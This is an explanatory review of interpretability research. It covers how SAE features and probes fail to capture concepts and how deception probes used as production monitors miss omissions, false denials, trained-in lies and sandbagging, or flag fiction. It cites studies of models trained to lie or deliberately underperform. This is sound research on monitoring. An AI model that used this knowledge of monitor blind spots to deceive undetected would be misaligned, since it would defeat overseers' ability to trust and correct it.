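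The experiment on "short" is stronger evidence because it tested what the network used. Removing the probe's direction from the "short" feature eliminated that feature's effect on the spelling. If the direction were only a sum of separate cues, later layers would have to add up those cues in much the same way for this to happen, so the network, and not just the probe, would be combining them into a whole. There is no comparable test for Imagenette, so the score of 0.998 doesn't show whether DINOv3 represents each class as a whole.

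In other cases the gap is in the network. The features for "b" and "m" often missed Indonesian verbs that begin with the prefixes "ber-" and "me-". Even where the probe classified the verb correctly, other features had absorbed only 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 "me-" verbs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model itself represents the first letter of these words weakly. A better SAE couldn't recover information that the activations barely contain. For the most common kind of letter feature in their study, the probe was right on a median of 36% of the tokens the feature missed, compared with 97% of the tokens the feature caught.

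Across all the SAEs tested, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed met the criterion for absorption. The sparsity penalty therefore explains some of these misses very well, but a researcher who finds a gap in a feature can't assume that the network represents the whole concept.

First letters are also an unusually easy case, because spelling determines which words start with a given letter. For "deception", the examples that researchers choose would define what the probe detects. If the probe and the SAE feature gave different results for a misleading but true sentence, the probe might be the one that captures the wrong concept.

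### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

Training favors absorption because a specific feature can replace a general one without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs penalize absorption by putting the features in a fixed order and reconstructing the activations several times, first with a small set from the start of the list and then with larger and larger sets. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the early features therefore have to represent broad information without relying on the later ones.

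In the example with 1,000 words, suppose the smallest set contains the S feature but not the "short" feature. The activation for "short" is s + h. If the S feature is active, the small set rebuilds s but misses h, for a squared error of 1. If the S feature stays at zero, the set misses both, for an error of 2. Leaving it at zero in all 50 cases of "short" therefore adds 50 to the error and reduces the penalty term by only 29λ. This lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive λ is enough.

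According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption, splitting and composite features compared with other designs in tests on Gemma-2-2B. But two features that enter at the same stage can still divide a concept between them, because every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other. Tian and colleagues also found that, in seven kinds of SAE including Matryoshka, larger SAEs miss more of the texts they should respond to.

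*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the features. Its method gives many features a more general parent feature and sets each of them to zero whenever its parent is zero. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", then "short" can be active only when "starts with S" is active, which rules out absorption between the two. If a feature stops responding during training, the method assigns it to a new parent.

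On GPT-2 small, the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had clearly less absorption and splitting than an ordinary Top-K SAE, and neither was consistently better than the other. The Matching Pursuit SAE, also designed to learn hierarchies, did worse than the Top-K SAE on both measures. Because of its rigid structure, the Tree SAE had many features that never activated.

A parent feature can satisfy the rule even if it is unrelated to the feature below it. Cao and colleagues found a parent feature that responded to time words such as "today" and "morning". One of the features that was active only when this parent was active responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The pair satisfied the rule because the parent also had small positive values on these words. They therefore also require both features to point towards the specific concept, using a probe to find its direction. By this standard, the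 Tree SAE had many more genuine pairs than the other designs, though some of its pairs still failed.

A tree may also be the wrong structure for what the network represents. Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for a letter usually responds to that letter near the start of a word, not only in first position. Words that begin with "tw" can therefore belong under both "t" and "w". The "st" feature that absorbed so many S words is also hard to place. A Tree SAE could put it under "starts with S", but it would then have to stay at zero on "RestController" unless the S feature responded to that word too.

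## How to test a given feature

The photographs that most strongly activate a feature labelled "car" can't show whether the label is right, since the label probably came from those photographs. A better test uses inputs that show cars without their usual cues, or the cues without cars. A researcher can first measure the feature's responses to a few hundred new photographs of cars and to similar scenes without cars, then set a scale on which the average response is 1 for the cars and 0 for the other scenes.

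### Six tests, in order

1. Show each part alone. Cut out a wheel, a window, a door and a headlight, and put each on a plain background. This tests content, because a feature that responds to a lone wheel as strongly as to a car needs nothing else.
2. Remove the part that seems to be doing the work. Paint out the wheels in the car photographs and, for comparison, an equal area of door. If the feature stops responding only when the wheels are missing, its content is limited to one cue and its coverage to cars that show it.
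3. Keep the parts and change their arrangement, for example by putting the wheels above the windows. This tests configuration, as the object anagrams did for entire networks.
4. Show the cue without the concept, such as a bicycle, a pram or a wheel leaning against a wall. This tests whether the feature's content includes anything beyond the cue, and measures its specificity where false alarms are most likely.
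5. Show cases of the concept that have none of the familiar cues, such as a car under a dust sheet. This tests coverage. Sensitivity scores from new examples that resemble the old ones can't replace it.
6. Change the feature inside the network and see whether everything that depends on the concept changes. This tests content in a fuller sense, including what the network connects with cars, such as engines and passengers.

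The first test suggests which part to remove in the second test and which cue to use in the fourth. The table gives the results we would expect from three features that all respond strongly to ordinary cars.

| Input | Wheel feature | Feature that adds up parts | Feature for whole cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel alone | Strong | Weak | Weak or none |
| A car without its wheels | None | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker |
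| A car with its parts rearranged | Strong | Strong | Weak or none |
| A bicycle | Strong | Weak | Weak or none |
| A car under a dust sheet | None | None | Strong |

Someone who stopped after the second test could not tell a feature that adds up parts from a feature for whole cars.

### Features for "reasoning"

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) applies versions of the fourth and fifth tests. Earlier researchers looked for SAE features that respond more to worked-out reasoning than to ordinary text, and took the difference as evidence that these features represent reasoning. But worked-out reasoning contains many phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so a detector for those phrases would show the same difference.

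For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded more strongly, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations that cover the main models, 23% to 66% showed an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

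The researchers ran a harder test on the features that didn't respond to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, to propose what pattern each feature detected and to write text with that pattern but no reasoning. They also had it paraphrase reasoning that had activated the feature. They then looked for texts without reasoning that produced more than half of the feature's maximum response, and for paraphrases that produced less than 5% of it. None of the 248 features they examined passed. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

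This is good evidence that none of these features detects reasoning cleanly, but it doesn't show how often they fail. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a feature with a sensitivity of 0.95 would have some. A random sample of reasoning in varied wording would give a better estimate of the failure rate. Ma and colleagues also point out that many features together could still represent reasoning.

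They suggest that the sparsity penalty may favour cues. Suppose reasoning produces a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1, plus a part that varies with the wording. The varying part also has a total strength of 1, but it is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with about 0.1 in each. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature value and sets any value below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a value of 0.7, while almost all the other values become zero. An SAE could therefore learn a clean feature for "wait" and lose most of the reasoning that comes with it.

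### Changing the feature

The sixth test is whether the network uses the feature as one would expect from its label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this as part of what it means for a feature to correspond to a concept. Strengthening or suppressing the feature should affect the behaviour associated with the concept.

To test a "car" feature, a researcher could suppress it in a model that answers questions about pictures. Some questions should not depend on wheels, such as whether the object needs fuel or how many people fit inside, and some pictures should show cars with their wheels out of view. If the model still recognises those cars but fails to recognise cars with visible wheels, it was using the feature only to recognise cars by their wheels. The researcher should also ask about bicycles, since worse answers about them would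 suggest the feature carries information about wheels in general.

If removing a feature labelled "car" changes the model's answers about ordinary cars, that is weak evidence for the label, because removing a wheel feature would also make those cars harder to recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar criticism by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who argued that a common method for erasing a concept from a network's activations can't distinguish the concept from something that merely accompanies it.

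### Sum or conjunction?

The first two tests also show how a feature combines its cues. Let r(A) be its response to wheels alone, r(B) its response to windows alone, r(AB) its response to both and r(neither) its response when both are missing. The interaction between the two parts is

r(AB) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither)

Suppose the feature doesn't respond when both parts are missing. If it responds with 0.4 to each part alone and 0.8 to both, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the feature adds up separate cues. If it responds with 0.1 to each part alone and 0.9 to both, the interaction is 0.7. Most of its response requires both parts, which makes it close to a conjunction. A feature that responds with 0.8 to either part alone and 0.8 to both has an interaction of −0.8, because one part can replace the other. The last term matters when the feature has some background activity. Subtracting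 r(A) and r(B) removes this background twice, so the formula adds it back once.

The measure doesn't test configuration if the parts stay in their usual places. A feature could activate only when both wheels and windows are present, regardless of which is on top.

With more parts, researchers can use the Harsanyi interaction, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi's work on bargaining. For a set of parts S, it is

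I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) r(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in each. With two parts this is the formula above. With wheels, windows and doors (A, B and C), it becomes

r(ABC) − r(AB) − r(AC) − r(BC) + r(A) + r(B) + r(C) − r(none)

Suppose a feature responds with 0.9 whenever wheels and windows are both present, and with 0 otherwise. Doors make no difference, so r(ABC) and r(AB) are both 0.9. These terms cancel, so the three-part interaction is 0, while the interaction between wheels and windows is 0.9. The measure therefore identifies wheels and windows as the group of parts the feature depends on. The number of subsets to test grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten parts to more than a million for 20.

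### What researchers have found with Harsanyi interactions

The interactions for all subsets add up to the network's response to the complete input by definition, so the sum doesn't show that any of them represents a concept. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) looked for evidence that the interactions are more than a mathematical rewriting of the output. They applied the measure to the output of entire networks, but the formula works equally well for a single feature.

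Only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had more than 5% of the strength of the strongest one. Many of these strong interactions recurred across inputs. For each category tested, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong ones in individual examples. When two networks learned the same task, 50% to 95% of the strong interactions in one also appeared in the other, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen interactions. A given interaction usually pushed the output in the same direction across examples. In a network that classified 3D shapes, the combination of a motorbike's light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples shown.

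Li and Zhang trained networks to tell indoor locations apart by wifi signal strength. The pattern weakened when they added noise to the measurements or gave some of the training examples random labels. They also trained networks to tell birds from backgrounds after colouring all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Interactions between several patches then became weak, as one would expect if colour alone was enough. Weak interactions can therefore be a sign that a network has learned a shortcut.

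*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network must have few strong interactions if no interaction involves more than a fixed number of parts, the network's average confidence rises as less of the input is hidden, and that confidence isn't too low on partly hidden inputs. When the parts were ten words from each sentence, three language models had about 30 to 50 strong interactions on average, out of 1,024 possible ones.

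Ren and colleagues also describe cases where the measure works badly. If each response contains independent random noise, the noise in an interaction between ten parts has about 1,000 times the variance of the noise in a single response. A feature that responds equally to any of several cues also looks more complicated than it is. With three such cues, all seven possible interactions are equally strong, and their signs alternate with the number of cues in the interaction. Later versions of the measure count these "or" relations separately. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that its revised interactions are sparser than the original ones and carry over better between networks.

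Most of this work comes from one research group. A newer paper from the group, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), found that different language models often share interactions between a few words. The interactions the models don't share tend to involve more words and largely cancel out.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a few interactions account for much of a model's output, but says that an earlier algorithm based on the Harsanyi approach failed in practice because it amplified noise. Its own method uses a different decomposition and can handle about 1,000 parts. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the method found that "never" and "fails" are positive together, whereas methods that score words separately give each word its own positive score.

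None of this shows that interactions correspond to human concepts. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of a concept in a network, and uses the Harsanyi interaction as a simplified one. A network's classification may depend on a light, a front wheel and a middle frame together, but people have no name for that combination.

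### Building the test cases

The fourth and fifth tests need examples in which the concept and its usual cue vary independently. Philosophical definitions help identify such examples for "deception". Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard view, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, whereas lying usually means asserting something the speaker doesn't believe. People can therefore deceive without lying, for example by leaving something out, and can make false statements without deceiving anyone, as in jokes and fiction.

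| | Usual cue present | Usual cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | A car with its wheels in view; a lie | A car under a dust sheet; a true but misleading answer |
| Concept absent | A bicycle; a false statement in a joke | A tree; an honest, true answer |

A feature for the concept should respond to everything in the first row, and a feature for the cue should respond to everything in the first column. A collection that contains only the top-left and bottom-right cells can't distinguish the two features.

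Examples can also differ in ways their author didn't intend. If all the deceptive texts are longer than the honest ones, for instance, a probe can succeed by detecting length. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write two new examples with the structure of each sentence, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something.

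GPT-4o then labelled every example again, using a definition of the concept. The researchers refined its instructions until its labels matched at least 90% of several hundred human labels, and kept only pairs in which the two examples received opposite labels. Each collection had about 8,000 to 15,000 examples.

Probes trained on the activations of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, detected ambition with up to about 92% accuracy. But a probe given only the average of the model's initial word vectors, before the model had combined the words, reached 87%. The templates had matched the sentence structure but not the vocabulary, and words such as "aim" and "reach" probably revealed many of the labels. Anyone who builds such a collection should run this check, because if word counts or averaged word vectors do nearly as well as the full model, the collection can't show whether a feature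 represents the concept or its vocabulary.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also tested the probes on longer stories in which ambition appeared in only two sentences. The probe's output rose at those sentences and fell afterwards, while an average of all the word vectors up to each point did not show this pattern. They conclude that the model does more than collect words. But a detector for nearby words related to ambition would also rise and fall, and averaging over a whole story dilutes any recent word. A better test would use sentences that express ambition in unusual vocabulary.

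For vision models, *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides images based on 30 experiments and findings from psychology, with programs for making new versions. Ordinary photographs usually contain several diagnostic cues, so a network can match people's answers while relying on a different cue. The *MindSet* images vary specific properties while holding others constant. One set, for example, lets researchers compare changes to the relation between two parts with changes that only move a part. Another shows objects with the top half flipped from left to right, which alters their overall shape but leaves most local details intact.

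With the toolbox, researchers can have a network classify altered objects, compare its activations for pairs of images, or train a small decoder to read a property from one layer. To test a single feature, they can compare its responses to the two images in each of the same pairs.

Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks. Unlike people, the networks weren't especially sensitive to changes in the relations between parts. They also did much worse on altered drawings, which people recognise more than 90% of the time. Some results were closer to human perception, but the researchers mainly report the layer with the largest effect in each network, and the pattern often varied between layers.

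### How the tests can mislead

Painting out a wheel leaves a patch that no training photograph contains, and the feature may react to the patch instead of the missing wheel. Painting out an equal area of door helps check for this, as do real photographs of cars whose wheels are out of view. The problem can be worse with text. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that keeping only a few words of a passage and a question can leave a model with nonsensical input.

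*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out that each way of hiding parts of an input tests something different. In its experiment with a model that matches images and text, changing the method altered the scores by at most 0.05. The choice can matter more for objects. In the MindSet experiments, networks treated a shape as more similar to the complete shape when part of it was covered than when a piece was cut out. A network might therefore still represent a wheel hidden behind a bush, but not one erased from the image. Testing with both covering and erasing would reveal the difference.

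A threshold can make a sum look like a conjunction. Suppose wheels and windows each contribute 0.4, and the network reports a car only when the total exceeds 0.5, so it needs both parts. If we score its decision as 0 or 1, the interaction is 1, although the evidence only adds up. A ReLU can have a similar effect inside a single feature. An upper limit creates the opposite error. If the response can't exceed 0.5, each part alone produces 0.4 and both together produce 0.5. The interaction is then −0.3, which makes the parts appear partly redundant. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes such an effect in a model that classifies reviews, where negative words seem to interact because the output is already near its limit.

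Measuring the total before the threshold avoids both errors. The value after the threshold is also valid, because networks build real conjunctions from sums and thresholds, and this is the value that later layers receive. Measuring both shows how the feature combines its evidence and what information it makes available to the rest of the network.

Test cases can reflect their author's mistaken idea of the concept, which is the hardest problem to detect. Someone who thinks of deception as lying will fill the fifth test with unusual lies, and a feature for false statements may pass. More examples from the same author won't reveal the mistake. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' work, one language model wrote both the training and the test examples and labeled them using the researchers' definitions. The researchers acknowledge that students provided the human labels and that some cases were subjective.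 Having people with different definitions write test cases independently would help, especially if researchers kept the cases those people disagreed on.

### Does the frog see a fly?

Suppose the tests show that a feature responds to wheels wherever they appear, and that later layers use it to recognise cars. Two descriptions would still fit every measurement. The feature might represent wheels, or it might represent cars and be wrong whenever it responds to a bicycle.

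Philosophers have long debated the same problem about frogs. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving spots, and the frog snaps at them. In the wild this usually gets it a fly, but the frog will also snap at a small pellet. The cells' response to the pellet is an error if they represent flies, but accurate if they represent small dark moving things, even though the frog gets no food.

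One approach uses the cells' biological function to determine what they represent. Teleological theories of mental content hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A system's function is usually whatever natural selection favoured it for doing.

Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's cells represent flies or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, snapping at either fed them equally well. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this objection has played a leading role in persuading people that the whole approach might fail. Fodor thought the cells represent small dark things, because flies activate them only by being small and dark.

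*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* examines the most common reply, which relies on a distinction by the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. In the same way, selection might have favoured the frog's cells for detecting flies, even though they also detect pellets. But two properties of the fly matter to the frog's success. The fly activated the cells because it was small and dark, and catching it helped the frog because it was nutritious.

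Ruth Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at the systems that use it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates her approach with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The calls mean "leopard" and "eagle" because those are the circumstances in which each response helps the monkeys survive. On this view, the frog's cells represent food, because snapping helps the frog only when it catches something edible. Karen Neander instead looks at what the cells have the function of responding to, so on her view they represent something small, dark and moving.

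Fred Dretske thought that if an animal has only one way of detecting something, it is unsettled whether the animal represents the thing itself or only the sign it detects. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing more plausibly represents the thing itself, because no fixed list of signs describes what it responds to. Other philosophers accept that the content of simple detectors is indeterminate, and think a representation's content becomes definite only when it is used in inference.

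In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection, and these theories can lead to different labels. On Neander's view, a feature that responds to wheels should be labelled "wheel", whereas on Millikan's the label depends on how later layers use the feature. If they use it only to recognise cars, "car" is a reasonable label and a response to a bicycle is an error. If they also use it to recognise bicycles, the label should be "wheel" on both views. Dretske's argument is a reason to give more weight to the fifth test, because "car" is a better label for a feature that responds to cars through many unrelated cues than for one that needs wheels.

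Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activations, from its content. The six tests measure how the vehicle behaves, but giving it a one-word label makes a claim about its content. Researchers can check both parts of a longer description, such as "responds to wheels, and later layers use it as evidence of a car", without first settling the philosophical dispute about content.

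## What a partial feature does to monitoring

Companies that run language models use probes to watch for misuse and dishonesty while people are using the models. If a company labels a probe "deception" when it responds to only some kinds of deception, the company will rely on it to catch kinds it doesn't detect.

### From activations to an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models. As the model reads a prompt of n tokens, a middle layer produces an activation vector for each one, x₁ to xₙ. The simplest probe computes

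score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

where w is the probe's direction and b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the prompt. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so this costs far less than having a second language model read every prompt.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Many studies avoid this choice by reporting AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe scores the negative example higher more often than not.

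The simple probe missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of long ones, in which the harmful request sat among very large amounts of ordinary code. The probe's averaging could explain most of the difference. If the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 with 20 other tokens but almost exactly −1 with 900,000. A linear probe that used the highest running average instead missed 2% of the long attacks, though it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the simple probe. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that averaging over the whole prompt had obscured.

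### An invented deception monitor

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests its "deception" monitor on 2,000 deceptive answers, most of them outright falsehoods because those are the easiest to write. The table compares this test set with an even mix of four kinds of deception.

| Kind of deception | Share caught | Number in test set | Caught | Number in even mix | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
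| Flat falsehoods | 95% | 1,700 | 1,615 | 500 | 475 |
| Omissions | 20% | 100 | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| Misleading truths | 30% | 100 | 30 | 500 | 150 |
| Feigned inability | 60% | 100 | 60 | 500 | 300 |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,725 (86%) | 2,000 | 1,025 (51%) |

The monitor is the same in both cases. The test set also gives the monitor's developers the wrong incentive. Raising the share of falsehoods caught from 95% to 99% would add 3.4 points to the test score, while raising the share of omissions caught from 20% to 60% would add only 2 points. On the even mix, the first improvement would add 1 point and the second would add 10.

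The monitor's misses are easy to overlook because they raise no alarm for anyone to review. Suppose the company starts using the model to summarise contracts, and its deceptive answers change from 1,000 falsehoods a month to 1,000 omissions. Correct alarms fall from 950 to 200 a month, and the model seems to have become more honest.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even larger differences in a real probe. They trained it on direct lies and applied it, with one fixed threshold, to four other kinds of lie by the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its detection rate averaged 49% across the four kinds. It caught 91% of lies in which the model followed instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human, and 96% of deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts. But it caught only 8% of denials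 from a version trained to keep the user's gender secret, and 1% of false denials of knowing how to do something hazardous.

Moustafa and colleagues didn't control the rate of false alarms, so the 96% overstates how well the probe separates lies from honest answers. The AUROC for those answers was 0.64, which means that to catch 96% of the lies, the probe must also have flagged at least about a third of honest answers. For the false denials the AUROC was 0.14, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

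Results for feigned inability also vary between models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied deception probes to models that deliberately underperformed. The probe scores were clearly higher than normal for one model across many tests, but for another they didn't rise when it underperformed.

### False alarms on fiction

A character in a story can make a false statement without the model deceiving anyone. Suppose the invented monitor runs on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain deception in an even mix and 5,000 are fiction. It flags 40% of the fiction and 1% of the other honest conversations. It therefore raises about 3,000 alarms, of which 2,000 come from fiction and only 51 are correct. The monitor would have a specificity of 0.99 on a test set with no fiction among its honest examples.

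Researchers have found this error in the best-known deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe works. It is trained on simple factual statements, each shown once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It doesn't see the last five tokens of each statement, so it can't succeed just by detecting whether the statement is true.

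When Natarajan and colleagues trained this kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a true answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

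von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide evidence for a similar explanation. In one of their tests, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. A probe for truth should favour 13, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.17 on such pairs, so it usually favoured the answer that followed the instruction. Seven of the eight earlier probes they tested scored below chance here. The eighth scored 0.96, but it ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests.

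Whether an alarm is false depends partly on the definition of deception. Natarajan and colleagues treat role-play as harmless. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round, because the answer could mislead a user regardless of why the model gave it. The owners of a monitor have to choose a definition before they can count its errors.

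### From one kind of deception to another

In its original tests, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on kinds of deception it hadn't trained on, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold intended to flag 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found an error in the code that set this threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%.

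Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, and its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It did best when the instructions openly asked for a lie and worst when the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. The researchers then trained 16 probes, each with instructions for a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these for each collection raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached 0.721.

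Choosing the best probe on the test data exaggerates this gain. The probe that scored best on half of a collection also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the advantage of matched probes is partly real. Probes trained on examples from the collection they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The activations could therefore be used to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, though these probes may have relied on other peculiarities of each collection.

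Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that lie because of their training rather than an instruction in the prompt. One of them believes the user is female but denies having any idea of the user's gender. They kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of what it told the user. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for and 0.52 on lies that came from training, where chance is 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold no longer separated them.

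These failures can occur even when one direction covers the different kinds of deception. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each, so the model had a shared direction that the narrower training had failed to find.

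Moustafa and colleagues also tried training a probe on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but this was never the best option. Their result is compatible with that of Ying and colleagues, who tested their broad probe on the kinds of lie in its training data, while Moustafa and colleagues tested theirs on other kinds. Training on more kinds of lie seems to help most with detecting those same kinds.

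### How much one kind of example teaches about another

Developers rarely have enough real conversations that show what they want to catch, so they ask language models to write training examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied how many examples a probe needs for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, one for each kind of conversation. For instructions, one set covered unjustified refusals and another covered replies that ignored a new document the user supplied. Four language models wrote the training examples, and the probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B.

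| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | AUROC on other kinds, real examples | Generated examples needed for half the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | 164 |

The first two columns show results for a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. Within a single kind, all three concepts were about equally easy to learn, and 7 to 11 generated examples were enough for half the improvement. The instruction probe needed more data overall because examples of one kind did little to improve it on the others. When the real training examples excluded the kind used for testing, the high-stakes probe still got 95% of the improvement, but the instruction probe got only 51%.

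Checkervarty offers a rough way to estimate the extra data in advance. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC on other kinds. The number of examples needed for one kind then increases by a factor of

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If every kind covers the others perfectly, T and R are both 1. If none covers any other, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instructions, with six kinds and T = 0.59, the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of the 13 with generated examples.

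Checkervarty didn't study deception, which may be a harder case than instructions. The formula doesn't account for cases where T is below 0.5, such as Moustafa and colleagues' false denials, in which a probe trained on one kind of example tends to get another kind wrong.

### Moving a probe to a different model

When a company replaces its model, a probe built for the old model no longer fits the new activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, move probes by running the same unlabelled texts through both models and learning a linear map between their activations. They recommend mapping only the directions that an existing bank of probes uses. Two probes, for instance, define a plane. A new probe almost perpendicular to that plane depends on information the map leaves out, so the bank doesn't cover it. Lee and Kondor propose that this probe should abstain, meaning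 that the company shouldn't rely on it in the new model. "Coverage" here refers to the concepts the bank can represent, not the cases of one concept that a probe catches.

Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to three other models. Only 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations lay within the space spanned by a bank of eight probes. On Mistral-7B, the privacy probe's AUROC was 0.68 with a map restricted to that space and 0.93 with a map of all the activations. Lee and Kondor define a "silent failure" as a concept that has less than 5% of its direction in the bank's space, but whose probe still has an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three models with the full map. They found 5 among 21 concepts with a bank of 11 probes, and 8 with a bank of five.

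The name is misleading, because these probes worked. There was no evidence in advance that they would, and abstaining would have meant giving them up. Probes in the bank could also fail. The jailbreaking probe was one of the 11, and its AUROC fell from 0.97 on the original model to 0.67 on Mistral-7B. A low share is a good reason to test a transferred probe on labelled examples, but the test is still worth running when the share is high.

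### When a partial monitor is enough

A monitor doesn't have to represent the whole concept if its owners know which cases it misses and have other checks that catch them. The invented monitor would be useful if it were labelled "flat falsehoods". Natarajan and colleagues recommend this approach, in which a company decides which kinds of deception worry it most and trains a probe for each. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider set of checks, although the detectors are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

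Adding probes also adds false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers, independently of one another, together they flag about 15%.

A second check adds the most when it catches omissions that the first monitor misses. Suppose the first monitor catches 20% of omissions and the second check catches 70%. Together they catch 90% if they never catch the same ones, but only 70% if the second check catches everything the first monitor does. The owners therefore need to measure the second check on the omissions that the first monitor missed.

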